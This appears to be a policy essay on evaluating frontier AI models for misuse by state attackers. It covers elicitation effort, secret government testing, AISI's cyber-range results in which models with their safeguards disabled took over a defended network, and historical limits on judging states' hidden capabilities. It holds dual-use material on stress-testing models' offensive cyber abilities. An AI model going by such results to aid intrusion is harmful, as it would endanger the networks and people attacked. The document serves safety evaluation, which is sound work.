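Most automated tests leave the model to work alone, whereas a state's specialists could choose its tasks, correct its mistakes and take over when it got stuck. The European Commission's minimum of 20 business days leaves little time for such work, which an OC5 operation could continue for years.

Direct evidence on how much this would add is thin. The best indication comes from the simulated networks on which gpt-oss and o3 scored zero unless Wallace and colleagues gave them hints. A hint is roughly what an experienced colleague would provide. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), which tracked agents' token use on machine learning tasks, suggests why extra computation may be a poor replacement for such advice. On an easier task, the agent made about 90% of its improvement in the first half of its token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens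 added only 2.1 points. When a harder task required a strategy the agent had not started with, more tokens refined its work without leading to better decisions, whereas a specialist who knew the right strategy could supply it in a sentence.

Expertise also improves the other methods. Project Zero's tools reflected how its own researchers work, and Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. A state with good specialists but little computing power might therefore get more from a model than expected from its budget.

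### Do newer models need less elicitation?

Barnett and Thiergart tentatively predict that elicitation will become easier, because developers may train future models to carry out long tasks unaided. If that happens, ordinary testers could get most of what a state could get from a model, and the elicitation gap would shrink.

Some evidence supports this. Wallace and colleagues tried additional methods on gpt-oss in cybersecurity, including a further kind of training and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, and none added more than four percentage points. They thought the model had already had so much general training for long tasks that little was left to gain. More recently, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's set of shorter cyber tests every time, using simple tools rather than an expert framework and only 2.5 million tokens.

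Larger computing budgets have so far helped newer models more than older ones. AISI measures a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If this pattern continues, a tester who keeps to the smaller budget will miss more of what each new generation can do.

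Stronger models may also make better use of elaborate tools. In 2024, Glazunov and Brand found that their tools raised GPT-4 Turbo to a full score but barely helped the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.21 over 20 attempts with the tools and 0.19 with the original prompt. Goemans and colleagues think that simple additions will matter less as models improve, while complex systems of several agents may matter more.

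On this evidence, the objection is partly right. Skill with basic tools seems to matter less than it did in 2024, but willingness to pay for long runs matters more. This is probably good for testers overall, because they can detect a shortage of computation more easily than a shortage of ideas. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, they know the score is too low. They would have had no comparable warning in 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo's low score appeared to show the model's actual limits.

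A state can't draw more out of a model than an evaluation does on tasks that the model solves every time. But on those tasks, testers have already found the capability, so they can't rule it out.

### Matching the effort to a named actor

Since nobody can test a model with unlimited effort, one proposal is to decide in advance which attacker a test should imitate. Goemans and colleagues describe a shift from asking what a model can do at all to asking "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" Zhang proposes that developers record the adversary's attributes before testing, as medical researchers register the plan for a trial. This would prevent a developer from stopping when the results looked convenient and deciding afterwards that the test was only meant to imitate amateurs.

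In the OpenAI study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues stated the adversary's skills and budget, so a reader can see that their conclusion covers an attacker with a few million dollars but not one with a billion. Other studies often omit such details. Gringras and Salahshoor audited academic papers on reasoning models and found that only 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether the researchers had turned on the model's reasoning, one of the most basic settings.

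A large developer could probably match the budget and staff of an OC3 attacker. Time may be the hardest of a leading state's resources to match. AI companies release new models every few weeks or months, so a year-long evaluation of each model would often end after the company had replaced it. Developers can continue testing after release, as Goemans and colleagues recommend, but they cannot withdraw weights they have already published.

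Developers would therefore have to extrapolate from what they can test to what a state could do. Goemans and colleagues think this is most promising for computation, where performance follows fairly regular trends. They consider it harder for new tools, and hardest for secret assets, where outsiders cannot establish a starting point. They also doubt that a developer could anticipate everything an actor might elicit from a model, even if the actor's resources were specified. An evaluation matched to an actor's resources can also go out of date, because the price of computation falls and the same budget buys more of it each year.

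AISI is working on a complementary approach that depends less on knowing the attacker. It aims to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as its budget grows. Testers would treat the named actor's budget as a minimum and continue for as long as performance was improving. If performance levelled off well below the dangerous level, and they had ruled out time limits as the cause, they could reasonably rule out dangerous performance for actors with similar tools and expertise. Matching the named actor's budget would not justify that conclusion if performance was still rising when the budget ran out.

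## What classified expertise adds, and how far secret testing can cover it

A developer can pay for longer runs and better tools, but it can't buy everything that a weapons programme or an intelligence agency knows. Its testers may lack classified facts, tacit knowledge and state-only assets. Classified facts could be written down but are kept secret, such as a measurement or the reason an obvious approach fails. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. State-only assets are things that only a government has, such as test facilities, data from past weapons tests, or software flaws it has never disclosed to the manufacturers.

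A security clearance solves only part of this problem. It lets testers read classified information, but it does not give them a weapon designer's experience or a place to experiment.

### Skill that nobody has written down

The best-known study of tacit knowledge in weapons work is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995). They argued that nuclear weapons depend so much on skills held by people that, if design stopped for long enough, later designers would partly have to reinvent the weapons. A version of the study appears as a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

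Part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is how badly the physicists of the Manhattan Project misjudged the task. By early 1943 the basic idea of the bomb was in place, and one leading physicist told a colleague that the rest would be easy once the nuclear material was available. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for fewer than 40 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, though some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories about how they worked.

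The designers talked about "judgment", the ability to foresee what a seemingly minor design change will do. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, that the US laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the country had only about 50 people at that level, so an AI company could not simply hire a few of them to mark a model's answers.

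Without such people, written knowledge helps less than one might expect. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952, its designers had all of Los Alamos's documents, but their first two tests failed. They had chosen unfamiliar designs, so missing skill was not the only reason. Dennis also cites news reports that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, apparently without speeding up Pakistan's programme much.

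These cases give some reassurance about AI, since most of what a language model offers is also written knowledge. But they are reassuring mainly about states that are starting from nothing, because a state with experienced designers can make much better use of a written answer.

Other evidence suggests that secrecy and missing skill are weaker barriers than they look. In the Nth Country Experiment, Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a credible bomb from unclassified sources, and according to Nautilus, they succeeded. But they did not have to build it, and much of the tacit knowledge is needed for building. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that skills can come from civilian nuclear work and that simpler routes to a crude weapon may exist. Equipment can also replace tacit knowledge. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once needed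 a technician with "golden hands" and now runs on a machine that any laboratory can buy. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but does not stop it.

### Three ways to get the wrong result

Each kind of hidden expertise can mislead testers. First, they may measure a step that the state has already solved. Suppose a model fails a cyber test of whether it can find an unknown flaw in widely used software. An agency with a store of such flaws does not need that help. It might want the model to search a huge network once its operators are inside, which the test does not measure.

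The second error is to leave out the step where the state does need help. Classified facts matter most here, because the published literature may not mention the difficulty that holds up real programmes. Barnett and Thiergart accept that proxy tasks might be valid for misuse, but only if testers understand the routes to harm as well as potential attackers do.

The third error occurs in grading. A model may suggest a small change that an experienced designer would recognise as the answer to a long-standing problem, but a grader with a good general education in the subject may mark it as irrelevant. The grader may also give full marks to a fluent answer that would fail in practice. More graders would not help if they all lacked the designer's experience.

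Marking a model's answers is harder still when they involve assets only states have, because sometimes the only way to check an answer is to try it. Weapons designers used nuclear tests for this. Dennis reports that between 10% and 30% of US nuclear tests served to check the laboratories' computer simulations, and that designers were often happy if a result came within 25% of the prediction. A tester with neither the simulations nor the test data cannot check a model's answer even to that standard.

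### A five-step example

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder on which a state already has many of the rungs and AI may supply some of the missing ones. The danger therefore depends on which rungs the user already has and which the model adds.

A hypothetical project has five steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. The model can do only steps two and four, but the state has already solved the other three.

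| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Can finish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Novice with the model | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| State without the model | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| State with the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If testers ask the model to carry out the whole project, it fails at step one and scores zero, however many times they repeat the test. If they give partial credit, it scores two out of five, which could be comfortably below a threshold. In a trial with novices, nobody would finish. All these results are accurate, but the model still enables the state to complete a project that was impossible without it.

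(The example assumes that the state could never manage steps two and four alone. If it could do them eventually, the model would save it time and labour, which is a smaller change and may still be a serious one.)

The obvious improvement is to test each step separately and give the model whatever it needs to begin. Zhang's proposal to supply the parts an actor could do unaided would do this. But to test step two, the testers need a correct result from step one, which may be classified. If the project has four steps and public sources leave out the fourth, the testers will never test it and will credit the model with one success. If they do test it, they need someone who can recognise a good answer.

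A government can provide the missing results and the qualified graders, so the natural remedy is to let people with clearances test models in secret. The United States and Britain have both taken steps toward this.

### Nuclear tests with Anthropic

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the energy department responsible for nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for ways someone could use them to help develop such weapons. The NNSA began with Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

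The published results concern a safeguard that came out of this work. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. To test it, the company generated artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and the NNSA confirmed which ones should raise an alarm. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, but it did raise some on real conversations, for example when users were discussing news from the Middle East.

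This shows how an agency can share the benefit of secret knowledge without revealing the secrets. It has two weaknesses as evidence about state misuse. The classifier works only on conversations that go through Anthropic's systems, so it could not detect misuse by a state that had stolen the weights. Anthropic also gives no results from the secret tests, so readers cannot tell which tasks the NNSA's experts tried or whether Claude helped with any of them.

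The work was continuing when Anthropic described it in August 2025. Two presidential directives on AI and national security in June 2026 mention neither the partnership nor nuclear testing of models, so the partnership's status in late 2026 is unclear.

### The 2024 memorandum and its replacements

President Biden had tried to make such testing routine. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the US AI Safety Institute, a civilian body, responsible for unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks before a model's release. The energy department would lead on nuclear risks, and other agencies would build classified testing in their own fields to complement the unclassified work. Developers took part voluntarily, and some of the policy was in a classified annex.

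President Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum mostly concerns AI that the government uses. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the change as a move from voluntary testing through a civilian standards body to in-house testing, with assurance as a contract term. The memorandum gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods "at appropriate classification levels". But testing whether an AI system works reliably for an American analyst does not show what a foreign weapons programme could do with it.

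An executive order from three days earlier, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, addresses misuse more directly. It orders a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not extend the process to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

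Thirty days is about as long as the 20 business days in the European Commission's Code, so the government's testers may know more than a developer's testers but do not get much more time before release.

The administration finalised the testing framework by early August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model. The NSA's deputy director discussed the programme in August without identifying the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

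The programme may also miss some of the models a state could use. Semafor's *View* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. A foreign government can also use models from outside the United States, and it may prefer one whose weights it can download.

Voluntary testing also depends on good relations between companies and officials. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March 2026 to remove Anthropic from military work after a dispute over the safety limits it wanted in its contracts, but that the NSA continued to work with the company. The White House's June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It allows exceptions of up to a year for purposes that include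 testing and evaluation.

### The civilian centre

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described CAISI's work as voluntary testing of major developers' models before release, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce, was formed in November 2024 to bring in specialists from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. Such a group could in principle combine the civilian testers' skill in elicitation with those departments' secret knowledge. The June 2026 directives do not mention the taskforce, and they give the NSA the leading role in classified cyber testing.

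By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that DualChem has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful applications. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered roughly 67% correctly.

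The benchmark is partly meant to measure how much a model could help a novice, so its scores indicate little about how much one would help a state's chemists.

### Britain's institute and its security agencies

Britain's AISI has published more. In December 2026 it released results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the network's security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

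This test avoids one of the problems in the five-step example. AISI gave the models a goal and left them to work out the steps, without planting a route for them to find. The testers therefore did not need to list every possible route in advance. One router had a configuration error that allowed an easier start than AISI had intended. Success was also easy to recognise, because the goal was to recover one specific credential. Cyber testers can therefore do without some of the secret knowledge that a weapons test would need.

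AISI's test did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and a state might supply tools and knowledge of undisclosed vulnerabilities that would give a model a different starting point. The test was also easier than a real attack in important ways. The network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and the models' safeguards were disabled. The NCSC cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

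The report shows how an intelligence agency's specialists can contribute to a test whose results and limitations are public. It does not reveal whether British agencies also run secret tests, or whether they told AISI anything about how states attack networks.

AISI's access to new models has become less certain, even though Britain is a close US ally. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House then asked both companies not to give AISI further models until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this to ITPro by publication.

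### A government's secrets and its rivals'

Secret testing deals well with one part of the problem, outside testers' lack of classified expertise. American nuclear designers know which steps are hard and can recognise a useful answer. They can also give a model the correct result of one step and see what it does with the next. If they got nothing useful from a model, that would be much better evidence that it can't help than a failure by outside chemists and programmers.

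It would still be evidence about an American programme. A rival may have taken a different route, as programmes have done before. According to Dennis, Soviet scientists had documents from a spy inside the Manhattan Project but still had to reinvent many of its practices, and the British ended up with a somewhat different device. In the example, American experts might regard help with steps two and four as trivial because they solved them long ago, while a rival is stuck on exactly those steps.

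The testers could try to avoid this problem by testing all five steps separately, which would reveal the model's ability at steps two and four without their knowing anything about the rival. But any capable model can probably do some step of almost any large project, so this method would raise an alarm about nearly every model. To decide which alarms matter, the government needs to know what the rival lacks, and intelligence agencies have been wrong about that before. The Manhattan Project, for example, began as a race against a German bomb programme that was not really under way.

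MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that practical knowledge also fades without use and can die out if nobody passes it on. The United States and Britain gave up biological weapons decades ago, so their testers may have less hands-on knowledge in that field than a state with a secret programme. Official testers' advantage is probably greatest in cyber operations, which both countries still carry out.

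### Secrecy and outside checks

There are good reasons not to publish all of this. A thorough test of whether a model can help with nuclear weapons would list the problems that hold programmes up, along with the correct answers. Even confirming that a model got something right can reveal a secret. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from printing one writer's guesses about the hydrogen bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the government lost, and that its attempt drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of the guesses. A report that a particular model had solved a particular problem could do the same, and rivals would learn from it which model to use.

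Secrecy also protects the test. Models can learn the answers to widely distributed questions in training, so Scale kept the DualChem data out of circulation. Semafor adds that early access gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, except for anything that would alert attackers to a new way to cause harm.

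The drawback of secret testing is that outsiders have to take the result on trust. Semafor acknowledges that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, has asked the White House to release its framework. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objected to decisions that rest on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

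Their objection is especially strong when a secret test finds nothing. Without the details, readers can't tell whether weapons designers spent a year on the test or someone spent a week asking casual questions. The agency may also have mixed motives. The NSA defends American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so it may want to use a capability that it would otherwise warn people about. Nothing in the public record shows that this conflict has distorted a test, but secrecy would make any distortion hard to notice.

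Much of the information outsiders need is not dangerous. An agency could disclose which version of a model it tested, whether the model still refused requests, and whether the testers could train it further. It could also say how many specialists took part, how many weeks they spent, and, in general terms, what kind of state they were imitating. AISI published similar details about Zero Energy, including the running costs and the disabled safeguards. Independent experts with clearances could review the parts that have to stay secret and report whether the work supports the conclusion. Barnett and Thiergart ask for such third-party review, but the White House's June order does not require it.

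## Why a state's maximum capability cannot be read from public information

Anyone who tests a model for misuse by a state has to decide how capable an attacker to imitate. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that outsiders can determine a leading state's capabilities, because governments classify the information and public sources allow only limited inferences. Classification may not be the only obstacle, since intelligence agencies, which see some of the secrets, have also sometimes greatly underestimated or overestimated other states.

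### Three meanings of capability

A state's observed capability is what outsiders have seen it do. Its current capability is what it could do now with the people, tools and access it has. Its maximum capability is the most it could achieve if it made one aim its top priority, moved people and money from other work, and sustained the effort for years.

Suppose an intelligence service breaks into a foreign ministry with a stolen password, and investigators publish the details. Readers learn that the service can steal passwords, but not whether it also knew of an undisclosed software flaw that would have let it into a much better defended network. It had no reason to risk exposing something so valuable when a password was enough. Readers also can't tell whether its government could have assigned hundreds of people to the job if it had cared more about the target.

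Observed capability therefore sets a minimum for the other two, but no upper limit. Even the minimum can be wrong, because a state can lose an ability it once had, as Iraq did with uranium enrichment after 1991, and a report of an ability may be false.

Nobody can observe a state's maximum capability until the state tries to reach it, and even its own leaders may not know what it is. For example, the first staffing plan for Los Alamos called for far too few people, so a spy with an accurate copy would still have forecast the laboratory's size very poorly.

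### What the experts agreed on

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts for their study of how to protect model weights. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six prominent people from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. RAND asked the experts to estimate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 theft methods was for attackers in each tier of operational capacity. It then showed them draft scores and held workshops where they could challenge one another.

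They agreed much more about the weaker attackers, OC1 to OC3, than about OC4 and OC5. They also differed more about spying and physical break-ins than about ordinary hacking. One of the most disputed questions was whether an attacker could have ready access to a large supply of undisclosed software flaws, a question about what states keep in reserve. The published scores are rough averages, so the score for OC5 does not show how much they disagreed about it.

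Some of this disagreement probably comes from unequal access to information. Any security professional can study what criminals do, but few people know the most an intelligence agency can do, and those who know may be forbidden to discuss it. A workshop can't resolve a disagreement if the person with the best evidence can't share it.

Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND does not say how many experts said this, and outsiders can't check the claim, but it is plausible because espionage works best when the victim never notices. RAND adds that most advanced groups operate for years before anyone discovers them. It warns that an analysis based only on detected operations would underestimate how often states use advanced methods and how feasible those methods are.

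### The operations nobody sees

Suppose states carry out 80 ordinary operations and 20 advanced ones in a year, and investigators detect and publicise half of the ordinary ones but only 5% of the advanced ones. The public then sees 40 ordinary operations and one advanced one, so advanced operations appear to make up about 2% of the total when they actually make up 20%.

Dividing each count by its detection rate would correct the error, but nobody has a reliable rate for operations that mostly go undetected. One sighting would suggest about 100 advanced operations if investigators caught only 1% of them, but about five if they caught 20%. The count also depends on chance. If there are 20 operations and each has a 5% chance of being detected, there is about a 36% chance that the public sees none.

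The advanced operations that become public may also be a poor sample. Some are discovered because the attackers made a mistake, so the best operations are probably missing from the record. Better detection can also be mistaken for more activity. If defenders improved their detection rate from 5% to 15%, the public would see three advanced operations a year instead of one, and might conclude that states had become three times as active.

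Even a fully documented operation can make a state look weaker than it is. Analysts often judge an attack by its full cost. RAND gives the example of a web browser exploit that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. An agency that already has the exploit can use it on the next target for far less, at least until someone finds and fixes the underlying flaw. An estimate based on the full cost would therefore understate how many such attacks the agency could afford.

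The public record probably understates what states do because of detection bias, but that bias is not evidence of how large the error is or that any particular hidden capability exists.

### Secrets that lasted for years

Public-key cryptography lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced the idea publicly in 1976, and it now protects most online banking and shopping. James Ellis of GCHQ had already proved it possible in an internal paper in January 1970. Ellis recounts in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then found practical methods in 1973 and 1974.

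GCHQ disclosed none of this until 1997. Diffie already suspected something in 1982, when, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre, he took Ellis to a pub and asked how he had invented the technique. Ellis deflected the question. An agency's claim to have been first deserves some suspicion, but Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel.

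GCHQ kept its work secret for much longer than it was ahead of public research. Cocks wrote up his method in November 1973, and researchers at MIT produced a more general version in April 1977, less than three and a half years later. GCHQ was also not ahead on everything. Ellis acknowledges that outsiders invented one class of schemes that his colleagues had not anticipated, and Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, adds that digital signatures did not occur to GCHQ's researchers. Ellis also underestimated Diffie and Hellman. In July 1976 he thought they had little idea how to make their scheme practical, but a month later they had a method.

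Another secret from the same period gave a longer lead. Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by comparing how it encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way. An IBM team knew about it by 1974 and designed the Data Encryption Standard, which became a US national standard in 1977, to resist it. Coppersmith, a member of the team, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that they kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publication would have weakened an American advantage over other countries. The full method did not appear in the open literature until 1990.

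The cipher itself was public all that time. Outsiders could study every step of it, and they knew that IBM had not published the reasons for its design. IBM was concealing a strength, but many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness that would let the government read messages. Biham and Shamir, who rediscovered the method and applied it to the cipher, learned of IBM's earlier work only shortly before their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, went to press.

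The Soviet biological weapons programme was a far larger secret. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons just as it began massively expanding its own work on them. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind. Western governments had suspicions, and when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the CIA blamed weapons research. The Kremlin denied this, but the Russian president later admitted it, according to The Spectator (1993).

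The West lacked a sense of the programme's scale. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. He described a network of secret laboratories, disguised as a commercial organisation, with several thousand scientists and technicians (Wright, 2001, *Vladimir Pasechnik*). By then the expanded programme had been running for about 17 years.

Open research lagged behind secret research by about three and a half years in one of the cryptography cases and by about 16 years in the other. Western intelligence agencies took about 17 years to learn the scale of the Soviet programme, and the public found out later. Testers therefore cannot assume a standard lead and add it to what they know. These cases also include only secrets that eventually became known. Ellis notes that cryptographic agencies normally allow disclosure only once secrecy no longer has any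 benefit, so the secrets most useful to a state today are the least likely to appear in a history.

### Iraq, wrong in both directions

Iraq shows why outsiders cannot correct for underestimates simply by assuming the worst. In November 1990 US intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated programme. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered one that was much broader and more advanced than any of them had thought. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 US presidential commission report on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, describes what happened next.

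The agencies were determined not to be fooled again. By 1997 they believed that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce material for a bomb once it restarted its programme. They had no firm evidence that it had restarted, but six years had passed since the war, and they could not rule out that the five to seven years had already begun. In October 2002 they concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons, and probably had chemical stockpiles of up to 500 metric tons.

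All of this was wrong. Investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme, no biological weapons stockpiles and no substantial chemical weapons stockpiles. They judged that Iraq's ability to restart uranium enrichment had been declining since 1991.

The WMD Commission found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. For example, Iraq had tried to buy strong aluminium tubes, which most agencies believed were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts treated the explanation as a cover story. The commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

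Analysts had little direct evidence about Iraq's programme in either 1990 or 2002. In 1990 they took this to mean that the programme was small, and in 2002 that Iraq was good at hiding things. Careless use of the argument from detection bias can lead to the second mistake, because someone who expects the best operations to leave no trace can always explain a lack of evidence.

The commission thought it was reasonable for analysts to suspect that Iraq still had weapons, given its record, but blamed them for letting that suspicion become a presumption and for failing to tell policymakers how little evidence they had. People who estimate what a state could do with AI will often be in a similar position. They can reasonably plan for a strong attacker, but they should make clear that its strength is an assumption.

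### When money does not produce weapons

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University, gives another reason for caution. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she examined the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, smaller ones in Iraq and South Africa, and Aum Shinrikyo's efforts, and argued that large budgets often failed to produce working weapons, or produced much less than the spending would suggest. Money could buy equipment and materials, but the work also depended on tacit knowledge, stable teams and competent management. Secrecy made all of these harder to maintain by keeping people from sharing what they knew.

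The Soviet programme shows both the strength and the limits of her argument. At one institute with a staff of 4,200, only about 30 people were cleared to know that the work was for offensive weapons. After nearly two decades of genetic engineering, the Soviet Union had stockpiled only older, unmodified agents, although some newer ones were ready by 1990. This was a disappointing result for such a large programme, but the stockpile was still dangerous.

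Her argument is a good reason not to treat a state's budget as a measure of what it can do, but it is less useful for setting an upper limit on the state's capability. Historians can study a weapons programme in detail mostly after it has ended or been exposed, so her cases would not include a successful programme that is still secret. The argument also applies better to biology than to cyber operations, where a team can test its work quickly and copy a working tool with almost no effort.

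### What each kind of evidence can support

Budgets indicate what a government could afford. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, several times the spending ceiling for one OC5 operation. Such a figure does not show whether the money produced anything useful. It also does not set a maximum, because a government can move money from elsewhere when a project becomes urgent. A country's total income and number of trained specialists do set a rough limit, but for a large state that limit is too high to be much help.

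Leaked documents are often better evidence of current capability, because officials wrote them for colleagues rather than for the public. RAND uses leaked documents reported by the *Washington Post* to show that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. The count is useful, but it is fifteen years old and doesn't show how difficult each operation was. American testers mostly worry about other governments, and a leak about one state's operations is weak evidence about another's.

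Officials also make public claims, which they may have reasons to exaggerate. RAND notes that Christopher Wray, then FBI director, implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. He was speaking to the congressional subcommittee that handles the FBI's budget. He may have been right, but a headcount is weak evidence of how good the best hackers are. Sometimes a boast is accurate. In 1938 a Soviet marshal declared that his country was "fully prepared" to use chemical and biological weapons if its enemies did. A foreign listener could not easily have told this from a bluff, but the country's leaders considered it a gross indiscretion, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*.

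Defectors can reveal things that no budget or satellite image would, but they can also lie. Pasechnik was telling the truth, and visits to Soviet sites from 1991 onwards and Russia's own admissions supported his account. The source known as "Curveball", who supplied nearly all of the American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities, made up his claims, and other evidence did not confirm them. According to the WMD Commission, CIA analysts gave his claims too much weight partly because they fitted what the analysts already believed.

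Even an honest defector knows only part of a weapons programme. Zilinskas explains that most of what outsiders know about the Soviet biological weapons programme comes from people in its civilian branch, where even managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions. The military officers who ran the programme have never spoken or written about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. As a result, outsiders still do not know whom the Soviet Union planned to use the weapons against, or in what circumstances.

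Criminal indictments can be very detailed. In 2018, for example, US prosecutors charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers with hacking offences connected to the 2016 election, and named the officers and their units. Foreign intelligence officers rarely stand trial, so a court may never test the accusations. Still, prosecutors have to believe they could prove their case, which makes an indictment fairly good evidence of what a state has done. But it can cover only detected operations, and prosecutors may leave out evidence that would expose a secret source.

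Published research sets only a minimum for what a state's scientists know, because they can read it and may also have unpublished knowledge, as the two cryptography cases show. But a secret government lead of 16 years in AI methods seems unlikely, because private companies lead much of today's AI research, whereas governments employed an unusually large share of cryptography experts in the 1970s. A lead in applying AI to weapons or intrusion seems more plausible, because the relevant knowledge is more likely to be secret.

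### Whether intelligence agencies do better

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit sources and compare reports that the public never sees. This should give them a higher and more reliable minimum estimate of a state's capability than outsiders have. The CIA was right about Sverdlovsk despite Soviet denials, and in 2002 the agencies correctly judged that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the United Nations range limit.

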